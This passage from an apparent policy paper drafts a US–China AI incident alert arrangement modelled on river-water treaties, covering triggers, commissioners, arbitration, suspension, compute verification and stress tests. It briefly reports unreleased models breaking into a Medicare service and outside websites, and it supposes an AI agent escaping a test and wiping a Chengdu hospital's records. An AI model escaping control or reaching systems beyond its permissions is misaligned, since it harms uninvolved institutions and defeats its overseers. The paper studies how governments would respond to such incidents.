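6. **Review.** Every six months the commissioners revise the list of developers and the alert thresholds. If they disagree, the gatekeeper picks one side's proposal unchanged. The arrangement runs for five years, then renews automatically for two years at a time until the governments replace it or one gives four months' notice. The alert clause has no end date.
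7. **Partial suspension.** Either country may suspend the commission, the data exchange or the dispute clause by written notice for up to six months at a time. Neither may suspend alerts or the monthly test. Leaving the alert clause requires twelve months' notice.

In the table, "new" marks what comes from none of the proposals above.

| Clause | River feature | Alternative rejected | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
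| Scope | The Danube alarm, which covers sudden accidents | A ban on large training runs | Elmgren and Koh |
| Alerts | The Danube's fixed thresholds and test alerts | Waiting for a threat to national security | First three triggers from Gomez and colleagues; the rest new |
| Commission | The Indus commissioners' permanent posts and compulsory meetings | Meeting when ministers choose to | Standing talks from Godek and Elmgren; attendance record new |
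| Data | Routine river readings | Contact only in emergencies | Routine exchange from Godek and Elmgren; data-centre figures new |
| Disputes | The Indus steps, plus the gatekeeper they lacked | A binding court | New |
| Review | The US–Mexico minutes, which adjust terms without reopening the treaty | Expiry unless both sides agree to extend | Five-year term, two-year renewal and four months' notice from Finke; the rest new |
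| Partial suspension | India's flood warnings, which outlasted its routine data | One agreement that stands or falls as a whole | New |

### What should set off an alert

The American proposal of September 2026 was to report incidents that threaten national security. Officials would have to guess, during an incident, how serious it will become. Gomez and colleagues show that legal definitions have a similar problem. California's AI law counts the theft of a model as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows, but the developer usually can't see what the thieves do next. World Health Organization rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. The first three triggers in the draft work the same way.

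Elmgren and Koh would limit the line to events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. That limit would probably have excluded the OpenAI model that got into an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026. It might also have excluded the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, in which unreleased models hacked outside websites. Under the draft, all of these count as a loss of control, so China would have received at least three alerts that year. That number seems about right, since officials would get some practice with the line without learning to ignore it.

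They also want notices to be voluntary, which would make the line easier to agree on. The draft makes them compulsory because a written duty seems to have helped keep the Indus commissioners meeting through the diplomatic freeze of 2022.

Written triggers will still miss some cases. Under the rules that Gomez and colleagues tested, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin needed no international response. The quarterly count of near misses is meant to catch such cases, though only after some delay.

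### Who sits on the commission

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The American government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), knows frontier models well but can't decide whether a company releases one. CAISI is also politically weak, as shown in April 2026 when the White House removed its new head after four days. China's foreign ministry can negotiate but can't test a model, and much of the country's testing expertise is in research institutes with no official power.

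The two governments' first AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, had this problem. Accounts differ on who attended, but by either account nobody there could both evaluate an AI model and commit a government. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials, so the talks drifted into trade. Asia Society says that generalists staffed the channel on both sides, and that this is the main reason the channel did not survive the change of American president.

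For that reason, the draft pairs an engineer with a senior official on each side. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing the State Department with CAISI, and the Chinese foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI there. Those pairs look sensible. Permanent posts should also help the commission outlast the people who set it up.

### Settling disagreements and updating the list

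The draft relies on the embarrassment of a published finding that a country hid an incident. A binding court would be stronger in theory, but neither government is likely to let outsiders rule on its security, and India has shown that an award has little effect on a state that ignores it. Publication is a mild penalty, though stated penalties were among the better-supported features in the research on river treaties. The deadlines are short because the Indus court took nine years to give its first ruling on the two disputed dams.

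The review clause uses final-offer arbitration, a method from pay disputes. If the United States wants twelve developers on the list, China wants four, and the gatekeeper thinks nine is right, the gatekeeper must choose twelve because it is closer to nine. China would have won by proposing seven, so each side has a reason to be moderate. On the Ganges, by contrast, a failed review left India slightly better off than the original formula did.

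A developer joins the list when one of its models matches the best model that was public on the day of signing, as measured by agreed public tests. Listing developers instead of models means that nobody has to reveal an unreleased model. The standard stays fixed as models improve, because a dangerous ability doesn't become safe when newer models overtake it. This differs from dividing a river, where a share of the flow works well.

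### Suspending one part at a time

A government under pressure to look tough may cancel the whole agreement if it has nothing smaller to cancel, as India nearly did in 2025. The draft therefore includes quarterly meetings that a government can publicly call off while the duty officers keep working.

Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving a limit on AI training, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. A country bound by a limit may need to leave quickly if a third country starts to catch up. A commitment to give warnings doesn't restrict either country's AI development, so the draft requires twelve months' notice to leave it, as the treaty banning nuclear weapons does. Under that treaty, a country at war also can't complete its withdrawal until the war ends.

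A government could still switch off its alert centre. Russia suspended its part in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, before the treaty ran out. The clause can only give a government a smaller gesture to make instead, and make it obvious if the centre is switched off.

### What each side could check

**Incident reports** are easiest to check when the harm crosses the border. If an American AI agent gets into a Chinese hospital's network and the US gives no warning, China has its own computer logs as evidence, though they may not show whose agent it was. Incidents that stay inside the US are harder to check, because China would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and company disclosures. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting can't replace outside checks.

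**Test results** are harder to confirm without seeing the model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a developer could one day use security features in its chips to prove which safety test it ran and what the result was, while keeping the model secret. But those features don't yet work across many chips at once, and a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Another method attaches a mathematical proof to each answer a model gives, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that this needs far too much extra computing for frontier models.

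For now, the commissioners would exchange only descriptions of their methods, such as how long testers try to break a model and what counts as a failure. They shouldn't exchange the most sensitive test questions. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that a test of hacking ability could also help train a model to hack.

The two sides also start with unequal access to each other's models. American officials can download and test most Chinese models, while in July 2026 the United States still restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users.

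Checking **computing capacity** means finding out what known data centres are doing and finding hidden ones, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes six ways to check. Three use chips or attached devices, and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and spies). The methods that rely on people could start soon, but their results would be uncertain. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers improve them.

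Methods for verifying compliance still have large gaps. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested whether electricity readings could reveal secret computing on an older Nvidia chip. If their results hold for a site with 10,000 chips, power readings alone could miss secret work equivalent to the use of at least 4,100 chips. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under strict conditions, that figure might fall to about 590. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a known cluster, but doesn't address hidden clusters.

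*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often make up for immature verification technology. That is probably true, but neither government seems close to allowing inspections. The draft asks only for power capacity, which the other side can roughly check against satellite images. Because the draft sets no limit on computing, a false figure would do little immediate harm. Reporting the figures is mainly practice for a later agreement that might need accurate ones.

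### Companies and models that anyone can download

The alert centre's two-hour period starts only when someone notifies it. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that New York's AI law gives companies about 72 hours to report a serious incident, and that Chinese rules also require rapid reports. An American warning could therefore arrive three days late without anyone breaking a rule. A company in California might not have to report a stolen model until the theft hurt someone.

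The federal executive order of June 2026 doesn't close the gap, because the pre-release testing it sets up is voluntary. The United States would need a federal reporting law, or at least contracts with the listed developers, before signing the arrangement. The companies already share some information about weaknesses and threats through their Frontier Model Forum, but the forum plays no part in compulsory reporting.

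Openly released models leave a bigger gap. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. The trigger for theft doesn't apply to such a model, and the trigger for loss of control barely does. Only the fourth trigger, an agent entering an essential system, still works, and only if someone notices the entry.

A rule against open releases would help, but China would probably see it as an attempt to hold its companies back. The United States has no such rule either, and has exempted open models from its testing framework. According to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, published by Tech Policy Press, China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed. If it does, the gap left by open releases will shrink even if the arrangement has no rule against them.

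### Who could play the World Bank's part

On the Indus, the World Bank mediated, raised money and later appointed the people who decided disputes. Nobody needs to raise money this time, since the United States and China can pay for two alert centres, and no outsider could offer either of them enough to change its mind. They are also already talking. That leaves an outsider only the small job of supplying the secretary and helping to choose the gatekeeper.

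The United Nations is the obvious candidate. It held the first full session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and will hold another in New York in May 2027, according to Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026). China likes to route AI governance through the UN, but the White House objects to anything resembling global governance. China's own World AI Cooperation Organization would be even less acceptable to Washington, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes left China out.

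A small country on working terms with both is probably a better choice. Switzerland hosted the 2024 talks, and Singapore has close ties to both powers. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have said whom it would accept, so this is a guess. The choice should be less sensitive because the secretary would hold only attendance records and the results of the monthly test, not model secrets.

To choose the gatekeeper, each government could propose five people and strike any of the other's names it couldn't accept. If more than one name was left, they would draw lots, the method the Indus treaty uses to pick the outsiders who fill empty seats on its court. If none was left, the secretary would choose. The governments should do this before any dispute arises.

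### Four stress tests

| Event | What holds | What fails | What an observer would see first |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American agent damages a Chinese hospital's systems | The right to ask and get an answer | The two-hour warning | A notice from the hospital about an outage |
| A military crisis over Taiwan | Possibly the alerts | The commission and the data exchange | A cancelled meeting |
| New American chip controls | Scope and alerts | The data-centre figures | A late or thinner quarterly exchange |
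| Models outgrow the thresholds within a year | The trigger for essential systems | The list of developers | Incidents involving developers not on the list |

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes a test on Monday night and wipes the appointment records of a hospital in Chengdu. The hospital notices on Tuesday morning. The company finds the problem that afternoon and, under a 72-hour rule, has until Friday to report it. The Chinese centre would probably ask about the incident before the company reported it, and would have an answer by Wednesday, even if only "we don't know yet".

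That answer gives China a reason to wait before calling the damage an attack. However, the draft doesn't provide for compensation, which China might reasonably want. It also depends on the centre being honest. If American spies had run the agent and the centre said it knew nothing, China would have little reason to believe the next alert. One sign for outsiders would be whether China's first public statement uses the word "incident" or "attack".

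**Taiwan.** Hotlines between the United States and China have a bad record in crises. Elmgren and Koh recount that China did not answer American calls on the leaders' hotline after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence telephone line went unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. China never formally suspended that line, but after Pelosi's visit it cancelled so many related military talks that the line became useless.

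The draft has a somewhat better chance because civilians run the alert centres and China could cancel the commission instead of cutting off the line. The monthly test would also show whether anyone was still answering, which was hard to tell with the defence line. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News, so the AI line might not have to carry messages about ships and aircraft. The AI line could plausibly survive a standoff like the one in 2022. In a war, each side would suspect that every alert was a trick, and the line would probably fail within days.

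**Chip controls.** The scope clause excludes chip controls, as the governments already do. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip controls stayed out of the September AI talks. Alerts should survive new chip controls, because neither side gains much by hiding a runaway AI agent from the other.

China would withhold the data-centre figures first, because a list of its largest sites and their power supply would help American officials decide what to restrict next. The draft therefore postpones those figures to the third year, and a new round of controls could easily mean that China never shares them. If the quarterly incident counts then became vague too, the damage would be spreading to information unrelated to chips.

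**Thresholds go out of date.** Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If a company needed 30,000 chips at signing to match the best public model, it would need about 10,000 to match that same model a year later and 3,300 the year after. The list of covered developers could grow from a handful to dozens, and the alert centres might not keep up. Sudden advances would make this worse. The transformer cut the computing needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of normal progress at once, and a review every six months could easily miss a jump like that.

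The triggers in the draft depend mostly on what a model has done, so they will go out of date more slowly than a fixed limit on computing would. But Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, and Chinese companies release most of theirs openly. Unless China closes its best models, anyone will probably be able to download one as capable as the best models at signing within a year. After that, the first warning of an incident is more likely to come from a hospital than from the developer.
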